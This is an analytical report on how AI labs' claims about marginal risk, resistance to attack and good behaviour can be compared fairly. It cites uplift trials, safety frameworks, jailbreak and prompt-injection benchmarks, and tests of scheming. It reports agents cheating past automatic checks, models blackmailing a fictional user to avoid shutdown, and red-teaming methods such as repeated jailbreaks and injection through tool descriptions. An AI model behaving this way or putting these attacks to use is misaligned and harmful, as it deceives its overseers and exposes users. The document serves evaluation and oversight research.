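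OpenAI was arguing that gpt-oss's lead over its rivals is small, and the unequal treatment in the middle row biases the comparison against that claim. Further training would probably have raised the rivals' scores, so the measured lead is, if anything, too large. Wallace and colleagues themselves say that they underestimated the rivals' worst-case capabilities and that most differences in set-up should favour their own model. The bottom row supports them, because most of the lead disappears when all the models are tested roughly as their developers released them.

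This defence covers only the comparison with open-weight rivals. OpenAI also argued that the further-trained model was safe in absolute terms because it scored below o3, which was below the threshold. For that argument, any capability the team failed to draw out of gpt-oss is a source of error. Wallace and colleagues list several ways an attacker might do better, including using larger training sets, building more elaborate harnesses, and restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. In their own tests, taking the most common of many answers did not help in biology, and no other method they tried added more than four points in hacking.

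Any mistake in the rating of o3 also carries over to gpt-oss. METR (2025) reviewed the methodology before the release and paid particular attention to ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory instructions. It was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not passed the expert baseline. When METR asked what result would count as High, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. Readers can therefore see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how far either model was from the High threshold.

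The review was limited because OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR needed the company's approval to publish. OpenAI says it adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. METR's table adds up to 8, probably because METR counts the request for clear criteria as only partly met. OpenAI adopted a larger share of the recommendations on elicitation, 5 of 7, including all 4 that METR considered urgent.

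The set of rival open models also changed during the study. SecureBio ran four more biology tests, in which the further-trained gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished, so those results leave out two of the three rivals. On hacking, the team compared gpt-oss only with o3, which nobody can download, so the study provides little evidence about what gpt-oss added to the hacking skills of existing open models. It also had no comparison group of people using only search engines. The evidence is fairly good that gpt-oss added little to the biological help available from other open models in mid-2025, but this leaves open whether those models had already added a lot.

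### Trials with people

An uplift trial measures more directly how much a model adds. Researchers give one group of people the model and compare their performance with a baseline, a control group that has only ordinary tools.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 used the internet alone, and the other 77 used the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no instruction and had to choose their own materials. The staff who judged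 the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The best estimate is that models slightly reduced success, but it is very uncertain because only nine people succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter of the rate without them or raising it to more than two and a half times that rate.

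Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect a rise in success rates from 18.8% without models to 40.4% with them, a ratio of 2.15. That ratio lies inside the interval, so the null result doesn't rule out an effect of that size. It does make a tripling of the success rate unlikely, at least for people and models like those in the trial.

Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. 68.8% of the group with models succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The group with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. The team then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.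 They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

The participants' lack of skill with the models might explain the weak result. Blocked answers do not, because the models' safety classifiers were switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the trial, but they presumably had years of practice with search engines and YouTube. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Some people in the model group hardly used the models, and 40% never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failing cell culture is an obvious thing to ask about. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so if poor use of the models was the problem, more practice of the same sort would not have fixed it.

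The trial also used models that labs have since surpassed with several stronger generations. Participants started with systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only in the last few weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk, and they did not test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. The trial is good evidence that models with high scores on biology exams in 2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but a lab could not use it to show that a model released in late 2026 adds little to existing danger.

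Labs run their own smaller trials, usually on written plans. In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and neither gain was statistically significant. However, the biologists used a version of GPT-4 that would answer dangerous questions, while the students used the standard version, which often refused. Some of the difference between the two groups' gains may therefore come from the safeguards.

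Anthropic ran a similar trial of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and reported it in the models' 2025 system card. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had a model without safeguards scored 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. The Opus 4 group's average was 2.53 times that of the internet-only group. Anthropic had calculated beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the added risk acceptable.

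That ratio depends heavily on the control group's average. If the people without a model had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have given a ratio of about 2.9, which exceeds the limit. If they had averaged 37%, the ratio would have been 1.7, and Opus 4 would have looked no worse than Sonnet 4. Both averages are possible, since Anthropic put the uncertainty in the control group's average at 13 points either way. The company concluded that it could not rule out the danger and released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. That was a sensible response to a result so close to the limit, and it shows that the results of lab-run trials aren't always reassuring.

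The control group in Hong's trial had no access to AI, and could read discussion forums but not post questions. Real novices face fewer restrictions, since they can ask an expert online or download an open-weight model. A lab could fairly say that a control group with a free model would be more realistic, and the newest model would probably then appear to add less. But such a trial would measure what the newest model adds to earlier ones, not how much danger AI has added in total.

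### Safety frameworks that take rivals into account

Marginal risk also appears in labs' own policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires safeguards for any model that reaches "High" capability in biology, hacking or AI self-improvement. Under its "Marginal risk" section, OpenAI could adjust the level of safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a system at that level without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's and offer evidence that they are.

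Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it was new. OpenAI has since begun to replace the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached its "Critical" level for the first time, and it still linked to the 2025 version of the framework.

To use the clause, OpenAI would have to estimate how capable the rival's model is and how easily people can get past its safeguards. If the model seems capable enough and its safeguards weak enough, OpenAI can conclude that the world is already more dangerous, that its own safeguards now prevent less harm, and that relaxing them would add little danger. Each step depends on tests that OpenAI runs or chooses to believe. The harder its testers work on the rival's model, the more dangerous that model looks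 and the easier it is to justify relaxing OpenAI's safeguards. The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than the rival doesn't remove this problem, because testers who attack the rival's safeguards harder than their own will find their own stronger.

OpenAI also considers rivals' models when its Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards for any launch are sufficient. Among other things, the group weighs the "baseline risk from other deployments", judged from a review of other companies' models and public evidence about their safeguards. The framework attaches none of the three conditions to this step, so a rival's release with weak safeguards could influence an ordinary launch decision without any announcement.

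Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had a similar clause. The company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept risks below acceptable levels. But it said it might lower the required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Version 3.0, in February 2026, separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company said it could not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

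Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that Anthropic's own systems look less risky in light of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic may rely partly on this argument to go ahead even when it judges industry-wide risk to be high. If it does, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what part the comparison played, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must both approve. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small.

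In an appendix, Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model (one that could automate AI research) if it has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will also delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

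The two companies therefore treat uncertainty about rivals in opposite ways. OpenAI's clause applies only if the company can confirm that a rival is dangerous, so the safeguards stay in place when it doesn't know. Anthropic's commitments to delay apply only if it has good evidence that rivals are far behind or well protected. Without that evidence, nothing in the appendix requires it to wait, and this is likely to be common because labs seldom have good evidence about each other's unreleased models. The policy still lets Anthropic stop for other reasons, as it did on 30 November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

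### Whether marginal risk is the right measure

Potential victims care about the total danger, which a safeguard on one product may not reduce. If an equally capable model is already free to download, a company that blocks the same answers in its own product protects almost nobody and makes the product worse for legitimate users. European transport regulators use a related principle, known by its French initials as GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing ones.

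Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that a company that builds AI carefully can make the overall risk lower than if it didn't exist, because rivals copy its methods and compete with it for staff who care about safety.

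These arguments are strongest where the existing source of danger is a true substitute for the new one. The comparison of gpt-oss with other open-weight models comes close, since an attacker can download any of them and retrain it. But a product with safeguards can add risk even if it is no more capable than existing ones. Suppose two chatbots know the same dangerous facts, and each independently lets 10% of attackers past its safeguards. An attacker who tries both has a 19% chance of getting help, which is 9 percentage points higher than with the first chatbot alone. The transport principle has the same weakness when applied to AI, because a new train usually replaces an old one, whereas a new model adds to those already available.

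Total risk can also grow without anyone being responsible for it when each model is compared only with the last. In the example at the start of this section, the best free model gave a novice a 12% chance of success and the new one added 3 points. If each of the next nine releases adds another 3 points, the chance will be 42%, and every lab will have reported truthfully that its model added little. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI's researchers wrote that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of small steps could eventually take open-weight models past the danger thresholds.

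OpenAI's rule that its safeguards must stay above the rival's limits how far they can decline, but that limit depends on how strong the rival's safeguards are. If several companies adopted the same clause, one careless developer could release a dangerous model, and all the others would be allowed to weaken their safeguards until they were slightly more careful than that developer.

The baseline may also depend on the lab that is using it. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If Anthropic's releases push competitors to move faster, Anthropic's own choices cause some of the danger from competitors, and counting that part among the risks that others "unavoidably" pose is misleading. Nobody can measure the size of that part or observe the world without Anthropic that Amodei uses for comparison. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that there may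 be no baseline at all for the danger that people lose control of an AI system, because this could not happen without such systems.

A fixed baseline would stop the drift. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises comparing a model with standard tools such as internet search. It rejects comparison with every available model because some widely available ones already lack sufficient safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted fixed baselines for part of their work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, compares the help a model gives novices in making known biological or chemical weapons with the help they could get from "tools available in 2021". Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses as its baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023. But the companies use these baselines to judge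 whether a model counts as dangerous. Their policies let them consider what rivals are doing now when they decide which safeguards a dangerous model needs, or whether to go ahead with it.

Fixed baselines are also getting harder to test against. To keep the control group from using AI, Hong and colleagues had to block AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines, on the participants' devices and the laboratory's network. Still, 4 of the 76 people in that group said they had sometimes used AI tools to study. Excluding them did not change the conclusions, but future trials will have more trouble finding novices who have learned nothing from an AI system.

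## Claims that a model is harder to attack

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both let the company release a dangerous model if its safeguards are strong enough, so the decision to release depends on how the company measures that strength. Labs usually report an attack success rate. If a lab publishes 2% for its own model and 5% for a rival's, the two figures may come from tests too different to show which model is safer.

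### When two rates measure the same thing

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions for a sound comparison. Both rates must estimate the same quantity, and each must be a valid measurement of it. In their medical analogy, a new drug isn't shown to be better if more patients survive two years on it than survive three years on the old one. A larger trial would make both figures more precise, but they still wouldn't be comparable.

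Their main example is a published test of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2, an old model from Meta. The newer method succeeded on 89% of the forbidden requests and the older one on 31%. But for each request, the testers collected 392 responses with the newer method and judged the most harmful-looking one, while they collected only one response with the older method. With 392 chances, even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once. The test therefore couldn't show which method was better.

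Unequal numbers of tries can also produce a weak baseline. Another study gave each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request, but tried the requests without a jailbreak only once. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated these plain requests 50 times on one of the safest models in that study, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak had scored 88%, and most of the others below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent power probably came from the extra tries.

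### The requests, the judge and the attacker

An attack success rate also depends on which requests the testers choose. The 160 supposedly harmful requests in the study of 17 methods included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly violated OpenAI's rules. A model that answers such requests gets a high rate without doing anything its developer forbids. Two labs that write their own lists of requests could therefore report different rates for identical models.

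Averaging over many subjects can hide changes within them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation FAR.AI, compared xAI's Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. Experts had found ten jailbreaks that worked reliably on Grok 4.3 for biological weapons, but none of that kind worked on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas tested, Grok 4.5 was about as easy to break as Grok 4.3, or easier.

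Someone also has to judge which answers are harmful. Let *α* be the share of attacks that truly succeed, *T* the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and *F* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly calls harmful. The expected measured rate is

*T* × *α* + *F* × (1 − *α*).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of all attacks truly succeed against each of two models, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. For model A, the judge catches 76% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, which gives a measured success rate of 46%. For model B, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives 60%. The judge's errors account for the whole 14-point gap. In a similar real case, two different judges often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

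Judge models also disagree with one another. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), five judge models assessed the same answers, and the share they called harmful ranged from 20.0% to 66.5%. Using one judge for every model removes this disagreement, but the judge may still make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's. Testers can find out only by checking its verdicts separately for each model.

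Finally, the attackers need comparable skill and resources. Timm and colleagues tested four companies' models with the same pool of publicly known techniques, which they combined first at random and then with expert guidance. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They also estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find one by random search, and FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the lower bound as about $14,000.

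| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The attacker's skill changed how much the models differed but not how they ranked. Grok had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini with random combinations and 1.7 times as many with expert guidance.

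Cost is a useful measure because it includes failed attempts, so testers don't have to pick a number of attempts at which to compare the models. But the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 is only a lower bound that depends on how long the team searched. If one combination in a thousand worked, a random search of 1,000 would find no working combination 37% of the time. The team also left out attacks that adjust to the model's replies. The results are good evidence that these two models resist ready-made attacks better than Grok and Gemini do, but they don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5 is harder to break.

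### How the number of attempts can reverse a ranking

Suppose an attack works 2% of the time against model A and 5% of the time against model B. Ten independent tries against A would succeed at least once 18% of the time (1 − 0.98^10). If A's developer publishes the ten-try rate and B's developer publishes the one-try rate, readers see 18% against 5%, and the more resistant model looks more than three times as easy to break. B's ten-try rate would be 40%.

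Real attempts don't follow this formula, as the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 showed, and differences in difficulty between requests can reverse a ranking. Suppose B's rate is 5% because the attack always works on 5% of requests and never on the rest. The rate after ten tries is then still 5%. If A's 2% is the same for every request, A has the lower rate after one try (2% against 5%) but the higher rate after ten (18% against 5%), so B is safer against someone who keeps trying.

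If an attacker repeats one attack on requests of varying difficulty, the success rate can't exceed what it would be if every try were independent and equally likely to succeed. An attacker who learns from each refusal can exceed that rate, because later tries are more likely to succeed than earlier ones.

Claude Opus 4.5's rates also rose more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which the success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of uneven difficulty in an experiment on Llama 2. Changing one of the model's settings mostly left the one-try rate near 20% but raised the share of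 requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries, because more requests had some small chance of working.

Testers also need to agree on whether an attempt is a single message or a whole conversation. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared 15 models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had almost equal attack success rates on single messages, at 2.19% and 2.74%, but over several turns of conversation their rates were 11.16% and 24.68%. Three Amazon models had lower rates in conversation than on single messages.

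### Attacks made for a different model

Giving every model the same attacks can still be unequal treatment if people developed those attacks against only some of the models. Gray Swan held a contest in which people used prompt injection to try to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks, and that at least one succeeded against each model.

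The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, helped analyse the results. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. A tester who collects attacks from weak models and tries them on a strong one will therefore overestimate how robust the strong one is.

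A model released after the contest can also benefit. If a lab tests it with the collected attacks, it faces only attacks made for other models, so its attack success rate may be lower even if a determined person could hijack it just as easily.

Ready-made attacks can also hide large differences in how well models resist stronger attacks. *aiXamine* (2026), a benchmark that scores jailbreak resistance out of 100, gave GPT-5 98.8 and Grok 4.1 99.1 on one set of direct jailbreaks. Against an attacker that adapts to the model's answers, GPT-5 scored 75 and Grok 4.1 scored 38.

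### The same attack through two channels

An agent reads text from several places, and testers often plant malicious instructions in only one of them. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, measured how much the location matters. They tested 13 models on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents use software tools for banking, travel and office tasks. They put identical malicious text either in a tool's output or in its description, and kept the task, the harness and the definition of success the same.

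For some models, the attack success rate depended heavily on the channel. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through tool output and 74.6% through the description. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, with rates of 54.9% and 6.8% respectively. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order when the channel changed. About 39 would change order if the two rankings were unrelated, so a model's rank on one channel barely predicted its rank on the other.

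Most such benchmarks use tool output alone. Sakib and colleagues compared each model's tool-output rate with the higher of its two rates. The tool-output rate was lower by 9.1 percentage points on average, but by only 1.4 points at the median. The gaps for Gemini 3 Flash (65.8 points) and GPT-5.4 (29.4 points) account for about 7.3 of the 9.1 points. The higher of two noisy rates also tends to be an overestimate, so the smallest gaps may not be real.

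One channel therefore gave nearly the right level of risk for most of the models, but it was less reliable for ranking them. When Sakib and colleagues replaced each model's tool-output rate with the higher of its two rates, 15 of the 78 pairs changed order. A lab could test its own model and a rival's through the same single channel, with the same text and number of attempts, and still report the wrong one as harder to attack.

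Testers who can test only one channel can use results from other tasks to choose it. Sakib and colleagues used three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks to find each model's weaker channel, then tested that channel on the fourth group. They picked correctly 76.9% of the time. Choosing this way raised the average measured success rate from 37.5% to 44.0%. Testing both channels and taking the higher rate gave 46.5%.

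Some defences that add to the agent's instructions greatly reduced attacks through tool output, but the agent remained much more exposed to attacks through tool descriptions. A developer that tested such a defence only on tool output would overestimate how much safer it made the agent.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese and US models

In September 2025 CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four US models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4). NIST summarises the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared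 with 8% for the US reference models.

Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights. CAISI could do this with DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't let anyone download GPT-5 or Opus 4, so CAISI must have used those through a service. A service can have filters around the model that a downloaded copy lacks.

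CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the test set-up in detail. CAISI ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers without added filters, and did the same with two other open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. It compared them with GPT-5.5 and several versions of Claude Opus, which it tested through their online services with the filters that the public gets.

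| | Security tests without added filters | Security tests with added filters |
|---|---|---|
| US closed models | No | Yes |
| Chinese open-weight models | Yes | No |

CAISI says it chose each set-up to match how people would use the model, either as a public service or as a download on their own computers. It warns that tests of the Chinese developers' own online services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

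That reasoning is stronger for jailbreaks than for hijacking. Someone who wants forbidden help from an open-weight model can run it without filters, so testing it that way is realistic. CAISI says its jailbreak results are only a lower bound on how easily people could misuse such a model, because they can also remove its trained refusals. But in a hijacking, the person running the agent is the victim and has a strong reason to add filters. Testing without filters therefore shows the risk to careless users of open weights, but probably overstates it for careful ones.

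Neither set-up shows which developer trained the more resistant model. CAISI could have come closer to an answer by also running the security tests on the versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that it used for the capability tests in the same report, which had the added filters turned off. This would have shown how much of the US models' advantage came from the filters.

The results for GLM-5.2 were mixed. In the hijacking test, CAISI chose the best of 31 public attacks for each model on one set of scenarios and measured that attack's success rate on another, so that a lucky choice would not inflate the rate. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than the other open-weight models but less time than the US ones.

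GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing an exploit step by step, and it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the US models did. A filter that detects hacking or biology content could make a large difference on the exploit and biology tests, where GLM-5.2 did worst, so those tests are the least informative about training.

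Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* calls the 2025 evaluation a political "hit piece". Hartford, who discloses making uncensored models, objects that CAISI left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral, which also tend to have fewer layers of protection than commercial services, and that it used private tests nobody else can repeat. The political setting was not neutral, since NIST's announcement quotes the US commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". CAISI did include one American open-weight model, gpt-oss, but the announcement gives a single 8% figure for the US reference models, so it doesn't show how gpt-oss compared.

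Missing filters are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 94% and 8%. GLM-5.2 had no added filters either, and it still refused most malicious hacking requests under a jailbreak. In *aiXamine*'s jailbreak tests, four open-weight Qwen3.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba scored between 98.7 and 99.5, higher than every commercial model listed. These were different tests of newer models, so they can't show what R1-0528 would have scored with filters. But they show that an open-weight model can resist jailbreaks well, which suggests that much of DeepSeek's poor result came from its training. Hartford also attributes the poor result to DeepSeek spending less on safety training.

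### Anthropic's claim for Claude Opus 5

In 2026 Anthropic published results from a Gray Swan test in which Claude Opus 5 resisted prompt injection better than any other model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The next best models were also Anthropic's, Mythos 5 at 2.6% and Fable 5 at 2.8%, and other companies' models in the ranking did worse.

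An outside company designed the test and the ranking includes the number of attempts, both of which strengthen this comparison. The lead over Mythos 5 is small, though. If the test had 500 scenarios, 0.6 points would be three of them.

The ranking's fairness to rivals depends on the settings testers gave them. In Cisco's comparison, multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast had a success rate 44.83 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode on than with it off, in an otherwise identical test. Cisco was measuring a different kind of attack, but a difference of that size could move a model from the bottom of a ranking to near the top. Readers can't tell from a rate after 15 attempts whether a rival had its reasoning mode on, or whether it had the filters its customers normally get. This problem affects the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% less, because both models are Anthropic's own and it knows them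 well.

The age of the attacks may also matter. If Gray Swan's test reuses attacks that people developed against earlier models, none of them were made for Opus 5. This would exaggerate its improvement over Opus 4.8 and its lead over older rivals. Testers could check for this by giving new attackers the same amount of time on Opus 5 and on each rival.

Anthropic also reported a zero success rate for attacks on Opus 5 while it used a web browser. According to The Decoder, that figure holds only with Auto Mode on, in products such as Claude Cowork. Auto Mode scans incoming material for hidden instructions before the model processes it, and blocks dangerous actions by the agent. The figure therefore describes a product with its defences on, and should be compared with results for a rival's product with its own defences on.

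Rivals' published figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's. VentureBeat looked at how four labs report prompt injection and found that they use different tests. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used a benchmark from Gray Swan and AISI, an automated attack tool, and its own browser test with 129 environments. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on an internal evaluation of connectors, which link the model to other services. OpenAI's system card for the earlier GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores for prompt injection but, as VentureBeat pointed out, didn't show how the rates changed over repeated attempts. Anthropic's zero and those scores come from different attacks on different software, possibly with different numbers of tries.

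## Claims that a model behaves better

A lab that says its new model behaves better is making a claim about propensity, which is how often the model misbehaves when it could. Propensity is harder to compare than capability. If two teams get different capability scores from the same model, the higher score is the better estimate of what the model can do, provided it involved no cheating. But two different rates of misbehaviour may both be right, because each team chose its own scenarios.

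### How the scenario affects the rate

The scenario strongly affects how often agents cheat, so a lab could get almost any rate between 2% and 94% by choosing what the agents see first. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, which could cheat to get past an automatic check. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and had no teammates' work to look at, 33% cheated. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

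Testers often build scenarios by trial and error on one model. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Some models tried to blackmail the user. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told the news site Transformer that the team edited the prompt to rule out harmless alternatives. If a model emailed the chief executive, for example, they added a line saying that the chief executive was on a plane. They continued until the harmful option looked best, although the model could always accept being replaced.

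Removing the alternatives that one model chooses is a reasonable way to test whether it can be driven to blackmail, but it can bias a comparison with other models. A second model may prefer an alternative the testers never thought to remove, and it will look better behaved for that reason alone.

According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, AISI objected in 2025 that many tests of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its users or developers, relied on anecdotes and had no control conditions. A control could show, for instance, whether a model was only following instructions. AISI acknowledged that some of the studies were well designed. José Orallo, an AI researcher at Cambridge, told Transformer that the useful questions are how likely the behaviour is, what makes it more likely, and why it happens.

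A lab that looks hard for misbehaviour can also end up with the worst reputation. When Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 might report its users' wrongdoing to outsiders, many people thought this was peculiar to Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude 4 You* that others soon got o3, o4-mini and Grok-3-mini to do much the same. Those models had looked better on this point only because nobody had published a test of them.

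### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran in-house tests on the other's released models. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It used Claude through the public API and usually left reasoning on. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside their models that would have interfered with the tests. The models are now several generations old, but the exchange is still unusually informative because OpenAI described so many of the ways its comparisons were unequal.

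| OpenAI's test | Result | What was unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret password or phrase | Claude level with o3 or slightly ahead | OpenAI left out tests that use its "developer message", which Claude lacks |
| Obeying the operator when the user pushes the other way | Claude slightly ahead of o3, further ahead of the rest | Testers had found the attacks on OpenAI's models |
| Resisting standard jailbreaks | o3 and o4-mini slightly ahead of Claude | The automatic grader made more mistakes on Claude's answers |
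| Tutoring in mathematics without giving the answer away | o3, o4-mini and Sonnet 4 without reasoning did very well, Opus 4 with reasoning much worse | OpenAI's models ran without the developer message |
| Answering factual questions from memory | Claude made fewer false statements but refused far more often | No model could browse the web |
| Scheming | o3 and Sonnet 4 lowest, o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning highest | Testers had built almost all the scenarios against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models |

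OpenAI wrote that it was "not aiming for exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", because the companies had different access to the models and each knew its own models much better. It also warned against sweeping conclusions.

The second test in the table put OpenAI, the company that ran it, at a disadvantage. Human testers had held long conversations with particular versions of OpenAI's models and found sequences of messages that made them break the operator's instructions. OpenAI then replayed the user's side of those conversations word for word to every model. Suppose two models each fail on 100 of 1,000 possible attacks, and 30 of those attacks work on both. If a tester collects the 100 that work on the first model and replays them to both, the first will fail 100% of the time and the second 30%, although the two are equally easy to break. The human testers could also adapt their messages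 to what OpenAI's models replied, while the replayed messages stayed the same whatever Claude replied.

The real bias was probably much smaller, since the testers may have found many of the attacks on models other than o3. But Claude's lead over o3 was small too, so the test doesn't show that Claude was better at obeying operators. OpenAI described the result as expected. The bias worked against OpenAI's own model, but that doesn't make the comparison more accurate. Settling the question would have required attacks developed against Claude.

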